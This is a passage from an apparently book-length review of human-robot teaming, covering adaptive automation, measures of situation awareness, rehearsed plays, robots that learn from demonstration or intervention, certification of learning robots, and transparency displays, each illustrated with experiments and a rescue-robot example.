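Automation can adapt to the person as well as to the mission. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested a computer aid that switched on automatically when people were missing things.

One study first measured how many changes people missed without help. Sixteen young adults supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets that the drone found, helped the ground robot when it stopped, answered radio calls and watched a map. Eight times per mission, an icon on the map jumped to a new position, and they had to press the space bar when they noticed. Although they expected the jumps, they noticed only 35 percent of those that occurred while they were working on the drone's targets. They noticed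 13 percent of the jumps that coincided with a flashing signal that the ground robot needed help. The signal apparently made people less likely to notice other changes.

Another 16 people took part in the main experiment. Each did 12 missions, four unaided, four with a fixed aid and four with an adaptive aid. Both aids identified the drone's targets automatically. The fixed aid always came on halfway through the mission. The adaptive aid came on at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the four jumps so far. A spoken and written message announced the aid in both cases, and people had practised with it beforehand. The table shows the results for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which people rated at the end.

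| | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon jumps noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, as people rated it from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both aids helped a lot. People with the adaptive aid noticed significantly more jumps than people with the fixed one and found the work easier, but the difference between the two groups' answers to questions could be due to chance.

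It is unclear why the adaptive aid did better. Most people missed so many jumps that it came on in 60 of the 64 missions in which it could have, and in those missions it gave the same help at the same moment as the fixed aid. It was held back from people who were coping only four times, which can't explain much of the difference. The result is good evidence that the aid helped, but weaker evidence that adapting it to each person did.

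The questions are also a doubtful measure of awareness. They required a yes or a no, so guessing should have produced about 50 percent correct answers. People without the aid scored below 30 percent, probably because they left many questions unanswered. If so, the aid may have helped partly by giving people time to reply.

Even so, the experiment shows that people can become more aware of the situation while automation changes during a mission without anyone's approval. But the conditions were favourable. The aid had only two states, which everyone knew, a message announced the change, and the aid took work away from people. By contrast, the robot that starts avoiding slopes gives its teammates a new behaviour to learn, which nobody has practised with. The experiment also measured people's awareness of the map, not whether they understood what the aid was doing.

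A system that waits for people to make mistakes may also react too slowly on a real mission, because measuring someone's performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, according to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo. They add that automation that turns on unpredictably could itself reduce awareness. Several simulation studies found no such harm, but Parasuraman and his colleagues consider it unclear whether this would hold in practice.

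### Measuring awareness when the right answer changes

The flaws in those questions are part of a wider problem, since nobody can observe awareness directly. Senaratne and colleagues review the main ways of estimating it. Each has weaknesses, and on-line adaptation adds more.

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers freeze a simulation at random moments, ask people what is happening and what will happen next, and compare the answers with the simulator's records. This measures people's actual knowledge rather than their own estimate of it. But researchers can't freeze a real rescue, and people may learn from the questions what to pay attention to afterwards. For example, the question "Which robot is avoiding slopes?" reveals to an operator that one of them is.

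Random freezes are also likely to miss a short loss of awareness. Suppose a robot changes its behaviour during a 30-minute search and the operator takes 90 seconds to notice. The chance that at least one of three random freezes falls within those 90 seconds is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. Researchers could freeze the simulation right after each change instead, but operators would soon realise that a freeze meant something had changed.

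The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks people to rate themselves after the mission. They judge how much attention the situation demanded, how much they had available and how well they understood what was going on. The usual score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

This method is easy to use in the field, but it depends on memory, and people can't report what they never noticed. Adaptation makes this problem worse because an operator who missed the robot's change will remember a calm mission, rate the demand as low and get a higher score than one who noticed the change and struggled to understand it.

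Experts can instead watch the operator and rate how well the person's actions fit the situation. This doesn't interrupt anyone, but the experts see only what the operator does and says. One common rating scale also gives a single score for the whole mission, so it can't show when awareness dropped. A better method compares notes from observers next to the robots with notes from observers next to the operator. This works for visible events, such as a robot driving into a ditch, but it can miss changes in the robot's software, such as a revised estimate of how slippery plaster dust is, because the observer next to the robot may not know about them either.

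Task performance, such as the number of casualties found, is easy to count but depends on much more than awareness. If a robot adapts well, the team may find more people while understanding the robot less. Smaller tasks within the mission, such as the icon jumps, are more informative because success depends more directly on noticing something. They still need careful design, because a low score may reflect a cluttered screen more than a confusing robot. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people detected 79 percent of changes to icons on a military map, but only 37 percent when a window closed at the same time.

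Researchers can record eye movements continuously without asking people anything, but the recordings show where someone looks and not what the person understands. In *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* (Chanel, Roy and colleagues, 2020), 18 engineering students fought simulated fires with a robot. Every ten seconds, the system chose at random whether the robot or the student would drive. The researchers combined eye movements, heart activity and use of the controls to predict whether a mission would score high or low. Their predictions were 74 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is promising, but they predicted scores rather than awareness. More autonomy helped the low scorers and hurt the high scorers, so a robot that took over from a high scorer by mistake could make things worse.

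Awareness latency, the delay in realising that a robot needs help, comes closest to what a fast-moving team needs to know. Senaratne and colleagues had earlier split it into the time people took to see a problem and the time they took to understand it, and related both to eye movements. But latency only applies when the robot needs help. The robot that detours through the medic's corridor doesn't need any, so this measure doesn't capture whether the medic noticed the detour.

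### A small test for a robot that changes

A test for robots that adapt should therefore start timing when the robot changes its behaviour, whether or not it needs help. It could measure whether people notice the change, how quickly they do, and whether they can predict what the robot will do after it.

Suppose researchers run a half-hour simulated search in which robots change their behavior six times. They tell the operator to report by radio whenever a robot starts behaving differently, and count reports made within 60 seconds of a change. They also check for reports during six 60-second periods without changes, so that an operator who reports constantly doesn't get a perfect score. An operator who makes a report after four of the six changes, but also in one of the six periods without changes, scores 67 − 17 = 50 percent for noticing.

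The delay score has to include the changes that people missed. Suppose a robot makes six changes. One operator notices four of them, after 15, 20, 40 and 45 seconds, and another notices two, after 5 and 15 seconds. Averaging only the noticed changes gives 30 seconds for the first operator and 10 for the second, so the second seems much better despite missing twice as many. If each missed change counts as 60 seconds, the averages are 40 and 43 seconds. The value assigned to a missed change should depend on how soon the person needs the information, so it might be 20 seconds instead of 60 when the robot is close to someone.

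To test prediction, the researchers describe a situation and ask what the robot will do. The results depend heavily on which situations they choose. In the table, the robot used to cross all four kinds of ground but has learned to avoid wet plaster dust. One operator has missed the change, and another has noticed a change but thinks the robot avoids slopes.

| Ground ahead | What the robot now does | Operator who missed the change | Operator who thinks it avoids slopes |
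|---|---|---|---|
| Dusty slope | Avoids it | Wrong | Right |
| Clean slope | Crosses it | Right | Wrong |
| Dusty level floor | Avoids it | Wrong | Wrong |
| Clean level floor | Crosses it | Right | Right |

Both operators get two out of four, so a total score would suggest that they know equally little. The pattern of answers shows that one doesn't know about the change and the other has the wrong explanation for it. The first needs to hear that something has changed, and the second needs to hear about the dust, which is harder to convey (see "Showing people how a learned behaviour has changed").

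The researchers also need correct answers to compare with people's answers, and an answer sheet written before the mission will be out of date once the robot changes. If the robot learns, the researchers may not know the correct answers themselves. To find them, they can save a copy of the robot's software at the moment of each question and later run it in the same situation.

The questions should come after the 60 seconds for noticing, so that they don't reveal the change. They should also follow quiet periods, so that a question doesn't always mean something has changed. Asking all four questions each time would take too much of the mission, since at five seconds per answer, 12 rounds would use four of the 30 minutes. One question per round would use only one minute, and the researchers could spread the four situations over several searches. They would need several searches anyway, because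 noticing five changes out of six instead of four could easily be luck.

Operators in this test know to look for changes, so they will probably do better than on a real mission. The test can also be adapted to other roles. Researchers could ask the medic whether a robot will come through the corridor in the next minute, but they shouldn't deduct points if the medic knows nothing about plaster dust.

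## Adapting within limits the team knows in advance

A robot that switches only between behaviours its teammates already know can do so without anyone's approval, because a short radio message or a few seconds of watching may be enough for them to know which one is active. But it will eventually meet a situation that none of those behaviours suits.

### Plays

A play is a named, rehearsed pattern of behaviour that people and robot both know. The idea comes from team sports. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the Hail Mary in American football, in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws the ball to one of them. Players who hear the name know what to aim for and that some methods, such as running with the ball, don't count even if they might gain ground. The players still decide exactly where to run and when to throw.

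The rescue team could have a "flat route" play, in which a robot goes to its assigned room without crossing any slope steeper than 15 degrees. The rescuers couldn't predict every turn it took, but the medic would know that it wouldn't come down the ramp. Calling a play takes a word or two, and an operator with more time can add conditions, such as keeping out of the east corridor. This only works if the people and the robot divide the task into the same goals and steps, a requirement that *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* also sets out.

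Plays can also reduce how much a robot has to report, because once everyone knows which play is running, the main news is any departure from it. Miller compares this to an anaesthetist who supervises several juniors by reviewing their plans, hearing periodic updates and letting only significant deviations interrupt other work. IMPACT, a control station for defending a base with unmanned vehicles, works similarly. Its software monitors each play and alerts the operator if a vehicle won't arrive on time, according to *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022). With an alert like that, the search leader could have learned about the four-minute delay before the robot was due. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that the system let operators manage a dozen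 simulated vehicles effectively.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested plays in a simulated game of capture the flag with up to eight robots on each side. Plays helped people win more often and faster when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. People did better still when they could also steer robots by hand, although their workload rose slightly. Flexible controls gave better results than restricted ones with four robots, but not with eight.

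In that game, people called the plays themselves, so they knew when a play had changed. When the robot chooses the play, they may not know it has changed.

### A robot that chose its own plays

*The Combat Causal Reasoner Approach to Robotic Control* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2010) describes a system built for infantry squads, whose members can't safely look down at a controller under fire. The robot took its cues from the soldiers rather than having to understand the battlefield itself.

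The system collected data from sensors on the squad. Digital compasses and trigger sensors showed where each gun pointed and whether it had fired, a counter tracked ammunition, satellite positioning showed where people stood, and a harness recorded variations in heart rate. Small programs turned these readings into simple facts. For example, if several soldiers aimed at the same spot, the system inferred that an enemy was probably there and attached a confidence value.

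The system then inferred what the squad was trying to do and looked for plays whose conditions were true. If several qualified, it chose by rank. The higher number must win, because fire support would otherwise always lose to attack posture, whose conditions are all included in its own.

| Rank | Play | When it applies | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow | No other play is active | Stays about 5 metres behind the machine gunner |
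| 2 | Attack posture | An enemy is present and at least two squad weapons are off safe | Moves to a set position 10 metres from the squad |
| 3 | Fire support | As for attack posture, and the squad has recently fired | Takes the same position and fires where the squad is aiming |
| 4 | Resupply a soldier | The squad has recently fired and a soldier is out of ammunition | Moves directly behind that soldier |
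| 5 | Resupply itself | The squad has recently fired, the robot is out of ammunition and it has the location of a supply point | Goes there for more |
| 6 | Support a soldier who can't fight | The squad has recently fired, an enemy is present, and a soldier is stressed and not firing | Stands between that soldier and the enemy until the soldier fires or calms down |

Finally, another program turned the chosen play into movements. A soldier could override the choice by naming a different play over the radio.

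Soldiers can often predict what the robot will do from their own situation, because it reacts to what they do. A gunner who runs out of ammunition can expect the robot to arrive. But a soldier behind a wall, who doesn't know that the gunner has run out, only sees the robot leave. To predict the robot, people need to know both the rules and what their teammates are doing.

An unarmed rescue team could use the same principle. If the medic has been kneeling in one place for a minute, the robots could stop using that corridor. The medic may only be repacking a bag, but avoiding the corridor unnecessarily would do little harm. The play for a soldier who can't fight also tolerates errors, because a soldier with a jammed gun needs cover as much as one who has panicked.

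### What the field test found

Dorneich and colleagues tested the robot with a squad of five, who used Airsoft guns to attack a single opponent across about 75 by 25 metres of open ground. In some runs, the squad's robot operator drove the robot with a joystick. In the others, the robot chose its own plays and the operator monitored it. The operator spent 70 percent of mission time driving the robot in the joystick runs and 10 percent monitoring it in the self-directed runs. Excluding the first two self-directed runs, monitoring took only 2.9 percent.

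An operator who only monitored the robot could use the time saved to take cover and shoot back, while one using a joystick typically stood upright and took no part in the fight. The operator also reported less mental effort and time pressure. Network traffic fell from about 484,000 bytes per second to 6,600, which would help where the radio link is weak.

But only one person served as the operator, so although the difference between the two kinds of run was statistically significant (p = 0.002), it can't show how much other operators would differ. The order of the runs was not fully counterbalanced, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The two percentages also come from different measures. The researchers measured remote driving from logs of joystick commands, but measured monitoring by asking the operator to raise a hand while watching the robot and adding up the time.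 A busy operator could easily glance at the robot without raising a hand. Even if the true monitoring figure were three times as high, though, it would still be less than half of the 70 percent for remote driving.

A more serious limit is that the test measured attention, not awareness. The operator's monitoring time may have fallen because he had learned the six plays so well that a glance was enough, or equally because he had become complacent. Asking him what the robot was doing and what it would do next could have distinguished the two. The squad's ratings of how far the robot behaved as they expected did not differ significantly between the two kinds of control. But with only five people, some without infantry experience, that is weak evidence of equality. The runs were also short, and the simulated fight was often not stressful enough to trigger the sixth play. Dorneich and colleagues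 list mode awareness among the problems still to solve.

### Adding a behaviour by demonstration

Somebody has to write each play before the mission, but learning from demonstration lets a person add a behaviour in the field by driving the robot the way it should drive. *Robot Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment, 2018) describes an early version for ground robots in disaster areas.

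Their robot divides its map into small squares and marks what each contains, such as road, grass or an obstacle. Blurred copies of the map record how close each square is to these features. Every feature has a weight, and the score of a route is the sum, over all its squares, of

weight × amount of that feature

The method assumes that a person's chance of choosing a route grows exponentially with the route's score. The software then looks for weights that would make the demonstrated routes likely. If the current weights lead to routes that cross more grass than the person drove over, the software lowers the weight on grass and tries again. The planner uses the final weights everywhere, including places where nobody has demonstrated a route.

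This takes few demonstrations. In an extended version of the paper, Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2022) used six to teach the robot to keep to the edge of the road, four to teach it to stay hidden beside buildings, and twelve to teach it to follow the road edge while avoiding possible explosives. They also let a person retrain it on the spot by driving it with a joystick, holding down two triggers to mark the drive as a demonstration. When the person let go, the robot updated its weights in at most 30 seconds. Starting from random weights, it still headed into the grass after three demonstrations but kept to the road edge after a fourth. Two more taught it to go around danger zones. This was an initial trial of the retraining and doesn't show how quickly a rescuer could teach a robot.

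The person who gives the lesson knows that the robot's behaviour has changed and why, without having to read a report, but the medic still needs to be told. Even the teacher can be wrong about what the robot has learned. When Wigness and colleagues tested the road-edge lesson in a second environment, the robot's routes were closer to a human driver's than an ordinary planner's were at eight of nine sites. At the ninth, the robot left the road, perhaps because the road was narrower there and had less grass beside it. In one danger-zone demonstration, the driver passed on one side of the zone, but the robot learned that either side was acceptable. That is sensible, but it could surprise a teammate who has chosen to stand on the other side because the robot never went there.

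One way to reduce surprises is to restrict what a demonstration can change. *APPLD* (2020) used a single demonstration to adjust the settings of an existing navigation system. The software divides the demonstrated drive into contexts, finds good settings for each, and later switches to those settings when it recognises the context from sensor data. The robot performed better with these settings than with the default or expert-tuned ones, and it also outperformed the demonstrator. Because the robot keeps its old planner, teammates can still rely on most of what they know about it, but they may not know when it will switch settings.

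Demonstrated behaviours can also become plays. According to *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for soldiers* (Brady, 2018), the most suitable learned behaviour can be activated for each mission. The team would still have to name the behaviour and watch it a few times. *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (Army Research Laboratory, 2020) describes how this might work before a mission. A soldier finds a river in a friendly area, drives the fully loaded robot across, and repeats the lesson until the system can give assurance that it has learned to cross safely. Rescuers rarely have a spare building to rehearse in, but they might have five minutes to practise with the robot on a wet slab near the entrance.

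### Learning when somebody steps in

A robot can also learn from interventions, when a person watching it takes over. Nobody has to plan a lesson, and the corrections address situations the robot has reached.

In *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), a robot arm learned to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Its initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. After four rounds, each with three attempts during which a person could take over, it succeeded 80 percent of the time. In a separate study with ten volunteers, people were in control about 30 to 40 percent of the time.

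The need for help often shrinks as the robot improves. *Training in Deployment* (2026) reports that the share of human control fell during one of its tasks. In *Mulligan* (2026), people and robots together completed 98 percent of 1,009 attempts at three real tasks, while the amount of intervention generally declined. But an operator supervised every attempt. The share of time a person spends steering doesn't include the time spent watching, and watching is most of the work that an operator with three robots has no time for.

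It is also hard to know what to conclude when nobody steps in. Korkmaz and Bıyık treat this as useful information. In their model, a person becomes more likely to intervene as this quantity rises:

value of the person's own action − expected value of what they think the robot will do − effort of intervening

If the person does nothing, the robot's action was probably good enough. That inference is reasonable when one person is watching one arm, but the rescue operator may have done nothing because another robot was stuck. The robot would then treat neglect as approval and learn to repeat a mistake. The middle term is also a problem because Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people's mental models of the robot are accurate, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If the robot adapts and people don't notice, that assumption fails while the robot is learning from their reactions.

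Even deliberate corrections are unreliable. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when it stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. People may not correct a robot that crosses the wrong floor at full speed, because that mistake is harder to see than a stall.

Letting robots request help can reduce how closely people need to watch them. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) ranked robots by whether they were stuck, how uncertain their policy was and how likely they were to get into trouble, then sent people to help the highest-ranked robots. In simulations with 100 robots, this achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the methods they compared it with. However, the robots all used the same policy, so correcting one could change how the others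 behaved. A searcher who had followed one robot all morning could find it behaving differently because the operator had corrected another robot two floors up.

These methods therefore leave teammates with different things they can still count on.

| How the robot changes | Human input | What teammates can still predict |
|---|---|---|
| Switches between plays | Rehearsal beforehand, then some monitoring | What it will do in each play, if they know which is active |
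| Adjusts an existing planner | As little as one demonstration | The general way it drives, but not its exact settings |
| Learns route preferences | About 4 to 12 demonstrations | Its routes over ground like that in the lessons |
| Learns from interventions | Continuous watching, or answering requests, with frequent control early on | Roughly what it will do where somebody corrected it, and less elsewhere |

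The numbers come from different robots and tasks, so they don't support a precise ranking of the methods. Still, learning from interventions seems poorly suited to an operator who has other work, but that operator might have time for a few short demonstrations if the robot rarely needs them.

### Choosing again from policies already evaluated

The behaviours in the set could also be learned policies that designers have evaluated before the mission. In their position paper of November 2026, Santos and Tumer propose that robots re-evaluate such a set whenever priorities or conditions change, and learn a new policy only if none in the set is good enough.

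Suppose the rescue robot has three stored policies, with these invented results:

| Policy | Dry floor: rooms per hour | Dry floor: falls per 100 rooms | Wet dust: rooms per hour | Wet dust: falls per 100 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Cautious | 8 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Crouching | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

On a dry floor, the cautious policy is both faster and safer than crouching, so it is said to dominate crouching. The two policies other than crouching form the Pareto set, the policies that no alternative dominates. If the leader hears a survivor and wants speed, the robot only has to switch from one of these to the other. Wet dust changes the set, because crouching becomes by far the safest option. A designer who had kept only the best policies for dry floors would have deleted the crouching policy.

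The robot needs a way to discover this without falling over repeatedly. In the proposal, it compares the predictions of its world model (a learned simulation) with what happens. If they no longer match, the robot updates the model with recent experience and uses it to re-evaluate the stored policies.

Deciding when a robot should adapt is difficult. A robot that covers less ground may have a worse policy for the new conditions, or it may be making a useful trade-off. Santos and Tumer give the example of the Mars rover Spirit, whose locked wheel dragged and dug a trench, exposing silica deposits that may point to once-habitable conditions. Robots may also work badly together even if each chooses a good policy for itself. For example, if all three rescue robots choose the policy that avoids dusty floors, none of them will search the dusty rooms.

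Santos and Tumer report no experiment. They say researchers should pursue other methods instead if predicted improvements repeatedly fail to appear on real robots, or if those methods do as well with similar data and computing power.

A stored set of policies helps teammates only if it is small enough to learn. People can rehearse three policies before a mission, and perhaps six. A set of two hundred might cover more conditions, but the medic would find a switch to policy 143 as unfamiliar as a newly learned behaviour.

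### When nothing in the set fits

Disasters create many situations that nobody has prepared for. Wigness and colleagues point out that mud or sand may cover roads after a hurricane, making what a robot has learned about how roads look misleading or even dangerous. Responders may also need a robot for a job its designers never considered.

A robot with a fixed set of plays still has to do something in such a situation. The Combat Causal Reasoner's default was to follow the machine gunner, which is easy to predict but not always safe. If a searcher is crossing a cracked floor that can hold only one person, a robot following 5 metres behind could overload it. Because following ranks last, the robot does it whenever no other play applies, so teammates watching it can't tell whether it has nothing useful to do or is in a situation its rules don't cover.

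A separate signal for "no suitable play" would help. The robot could stop somewhere safe and request a demonstration, which would require little attention as long as it happened rarely. Existing control systems have narrower versions of this, such as the drones Miller mentions that return to a set point when they lose their control signal. But the robot also has to detect that its plays don't fit, and it can't report that a floor is slippery if it has no way to measure slipperiness.

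*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) goes further and argues that fixed policies are not a safer alternative to learning, because they either degrade or need human intervention as the world changes. This is convincing for robots used over months, but less so for a half-hour search. A robot with a fixed policy may lose some time avoiding slopes it could have crossed, while one that learns the wrong lesson on a staircase may fall on somebody. Which risk is greater depends on how much the site differs from what the designers expected, and the team may not find that out until the search is under way.

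### Certifying a robot that keeps learning

Before people work next to a robot, somebody normally tests it and approves it for a particular use. With six plays, testers can check each play and all 30 switches from one to another. They can't check every kind of floor, but the robot they approve is the one that enters the building. A robot that learns in the field changes after they approve it. According to the Army Research Laboratory, the US Defense Innovation Board noted in 2019 how hard it is to keep certifying that such systems have not learned behaviours outside their intended use.

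Repeating the tests after every update would take too long. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot falls in fewer than one room in a hundred, testers need about 300 consecutive rooms without a fall, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. At one room a minute, that is five hours for each update. The four-legged robot that learned from its own footsteps accepted ten or eleven updates in one fairly short walk. Simulated tests are faster, but the simulation would have to include conditions nobody expected, such as the wet plaster dust.

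Testers might not have to repeat every safety check after an update. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends working out which checks each update affects and repeating those. This could save a lot of time after a change to one setting, but it is harder to say which checks are unaffected by an update to a neural network. The survey also warns that better task performance doesn't show that an update is safe. An update can disrupt the parts that are supposed to catch errors, so the new policy needs testing together with its monitor, safety filter and fallback behaviour.

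*ARC* (2026) describes two ways to manage the problem. In the first, a robot changes only through numbered releases that have passed regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. The paper's example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. A search robot managed this way could not learn a new behaviour halfway through a search. In the second, the robot keeps its authorisation only while its current performance supports it. That allows learning, but in a collapsed building the first evidence of poor performance could be an accident.

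Approving the learning process instead of each behaviour it produces would avoid some of the delay. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) concludes that certifiers of self-changing humanoids will have to do this, but that nobody can yet. Robot-safety standards are written for machines that don't change, there is no agreed way to audit a change afterwards, and it is unclear who is responsible if a learned behaviour injures someone. Changes are easier to audit when they happen outside the network's weights, for example in code. This favours plays, because an investigator can read in a log that the robot switched to "flat route" at 10:20, but can't read changed weights in the same way.

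*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes keeping the safety case open to revision during use. Each claim about the robot would come with its evidence and assumptions, and new evidence could strengthen or overturn the claim. For the rescue robot, the claim that it can cross 25-degree slopes might be based on tests on dry concrete. When the robot slipped on wet dust, the system would mark that claim as no longer supported. The proposal is still a research agenda, and it deals only with safety, not with whether teammates can predict what the robot will do.

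## What the robot should show about its behaviour

The people inside a building need to know where a robot is going and why, even if a safety case has established that it is fit to enter. They learn this from what the robot displays and how it moves. Transparency is how much a robot shows of its actions, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. Rescuers have to guess why a robot has taken a detour if it shows too little, but reading too much information takes time they need for the search.

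### Actions, reasons and predictions

Designers often use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which US Army researchers proposed in 2014. Its three levels correspond to perception, comprehension and projection. At level 1, a robot shows its current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it has to work within. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely that is and how uncertain the prediction is. The rescue robot that now avoids slopes could send these messages:

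| Level | Message | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions and goals | "Going to north stairwell by east corridor. Avoiding slopes over 15 degrees since 10:20." | See that the robot is working and where it is heading |
| 2. Reasons | "Slipped on wet plaster dust. Direct route has a 22-degree ramp." | Rule out a failing motor and judge whether the detour is sensible |
| 3. Predictions and uncertainty | "In east corridor in 1 minute. Arriving 10:31, 4 minutes late. Grip on dry slopes uncertain." | Warn the medic, tell the leader and decide whether to test a dry slope |

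The words "since 10:20" are an addition to the model, which describes a robot's current behaviour and doesn't require it to mark what is new. Without them, an operator could read "avoiding slopes" and assume the robot had always done so. The messages are also written for a robot that has only lowered a slope limit, not one that has learned to avoid ground that looks like wet dust (see "Showing people how a learned behaviour has changed").

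The levels depend on one another when a robot changes. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extended the model to cover this dependence. A new plan changes which constraints matter to the robot, and new reasoning changes its predictions. For the rescue robot, a lower slope limit changes the route, delays arrival and puts a different person in the robot's way. A screen that updated the slope limit but kept the old arrival time would leave the leader with a wrong schedule.

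### The Autonomous Squad Member

The Army researchers tested the model on the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The robot weighs competing aims, such as saving time and its own resources, then moves forward, goes around an obstacle or takes cover.

In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), 60 people monitored this robot while looking for threats in a virtual environment. Each person used four displays, in an order that varied between people. The simplest showed the robot's location, goal and resources, and what it had detected about its surroundings and the squad. The next added the robot's main motive, such as saving time. A third added predictions of its resource use and arrival time. The fullest also showed uncertainty, as a glow around some icons.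 The researchers measured awareness with questions like those in SAGAT.

People predicted the robot's future state better when the display included predictions than with either of the simpler displays. They also understood its reasons better than when the display showed the motive without predictions. Adding uncertainty didn't help further. Workload and knowledge of basic facts, such as what the robot was doing, didn't differ between displays. The effects were modest. The choice of display accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in how well people understood the robot's reasons.

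Predictions improved people's understanding of the robot's reasons, which is surprising because both displays showed the same motive. Perhaps people understand a motive better when they also see its consequences. "Saving time" is vague, but an operator who also sees that the other route would take four minutes longer can tell why the robot rejected it.

An earlier experiment with the same imaginary robot had less encouraging results. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) gave three groups of 15 students different displays and asked them questions during six short missions.

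| | Status only | Status and surroundings | Status, surroundings, predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on four questions that every display could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| "Why were the resources reduced?" | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 38 | 37 | 41 |

The large apparent benefit in the middle row comes from a question that Boyce and colleagues considered unfair to the status group and left out of the comparison, because those students couldn't see the hazards that had reduced the robot's resources. On each of the four questions that everyone could answer, the differences between groups could have been due to chance. People who can read an answer on a screen will answer better than people who can't, so such a result matters only if they need the answer to do their job. Neither experiment measured whether people noticed a lasting change in how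 the robot behaved.

### What 17 experiments found

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, selected from 1,714 search results across three databases. In the nine experiments that measured situation awareness, transparency either improved it or had no effect. Workload rose in only two of the 17.

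The benefits depended on people's tasks. The last column of the table compares these tasks with the three ways of involving a person when a robot changes its behaviour.

| People's task | Experiments | Effect of more transparency | Most similar to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to proposals | 6 | Often better decisions about which proposals to accept, without more workload | Approval |
| Supervising, and stepping in when needed | 5 | Mostly better performance, often with better awareness and less workload | Veto |
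| Only monitoring | 6 | Unclear | Notice |

The evidence is therefore weakest for notice, which saves the most oversight and a team with many adapting robots would probably use most. That may be partly because monitoring experiments gave people no way to act on what they learned, so most didn't measure performance. A search leader who receives a notice, by contrast, can change the schedule.

The review can't show how large the benefits are, because some experiments reported too few statistics for their results to be combined. Some were also small, with as few as 10 participants, so some that found no effect may have had too few people to detect one. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without relevant expertise. Only four used experts, and in two of those the experts were ordinary car drivers.

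The location of the information also seems to matter. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. In two of them, the displays showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it was controlling, and some of the automation also announced its activities aloud. Operators responded faster and found the work easier. In the third, separate screens showed the activities of an automated system that ran the whole plant. Operators' awareness didn't improve, and they detected fewer deviations in the plant. The automation also differed between the experiments, so they don't isolate the effect of display location, but the separate screens may have drawn attention away from the plant. A rescue operator would probably do better if "avoiding slopes" appeared beside the robot on the map rather than in a separate window.

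### The cost of more information

At a high operational tempo, even useful information can take more time to read than it is worth. The rescue robot's three messages total about 40 words, which take about ten seconds to read at four words per second. If each of three robots changes its behaviour every two minutes, reading such messages in full takes 25 percent of the operator's time, compared with 5 percent for two-second notices.

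Extra information slowed people down in some experiments but not in others. Chen and colleagues describe two in which students reviewed plans that software suggested for unmanned vehicles. Students made the best decisions with the fullest display in both, but took longer to respond only in the one where that display showed uncertainty separately from the predictions. The fullest display may have helped these students because they had a choice to make, unlike the people who were only monitoring a robot and weren't helped by a glow around the icons.

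Adding information to a good message can also undo its benefit. RoboLeader, another system that Chen and colleagues describe, recommended route changes to a person guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people were less inclined to accept its recommendations uncritically and chose better routes than when it gave none. When it also gave the age of the information, as in "1 hour", they did about as badly as with no reason. The researchers suspect that people found the time ambiguous. In a second experiment, where people could see information about both routes, reasons did little good and even seemed to make people prone to complacency perform worse.

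Some additions are too obvious to be useful. In one of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, a robot explained that it had seen an obstacle on one side and was turning the other way. Adding that this was to avoid a collision didn't improve anyone's awareness but increased workload, apparently because there was more to read.

Nobody needs all three levels all the time, which is the best reply to the objection. Chen and colleagues argue that the content should suit the operator's role, and that the amount of reasoning shown should depend on what the person already knows. The medic needs only "in east corridor in 1 minute", which takes about two seconds to read. The leader needs the arrival time. The operator needs the reason when deciding whether to override the detour, but perhaps not while freeing another robot (see "When the robot should interrupt"). *A pilot-wellness-informed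 ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026) suggests that pilots in combat may do better with a recommendation, its rationale, the system's confidence and the next action than with an exhaustive explanation. This seems sensible, but the paper proposes it as something to test and reports no experiment.

Software that selects information for people may be wrong about what they are doing. It might send the corridor warning to the searcher because it has wrongly inferred that the medic has left. The Autonomous Squad Member's display showed the robot's estimate of what its human teammates were doing. A similar line on the medic's screen, such as "medic: outside building", would take a second to read and would let the medic correct the mistake.

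### Letting operators choose

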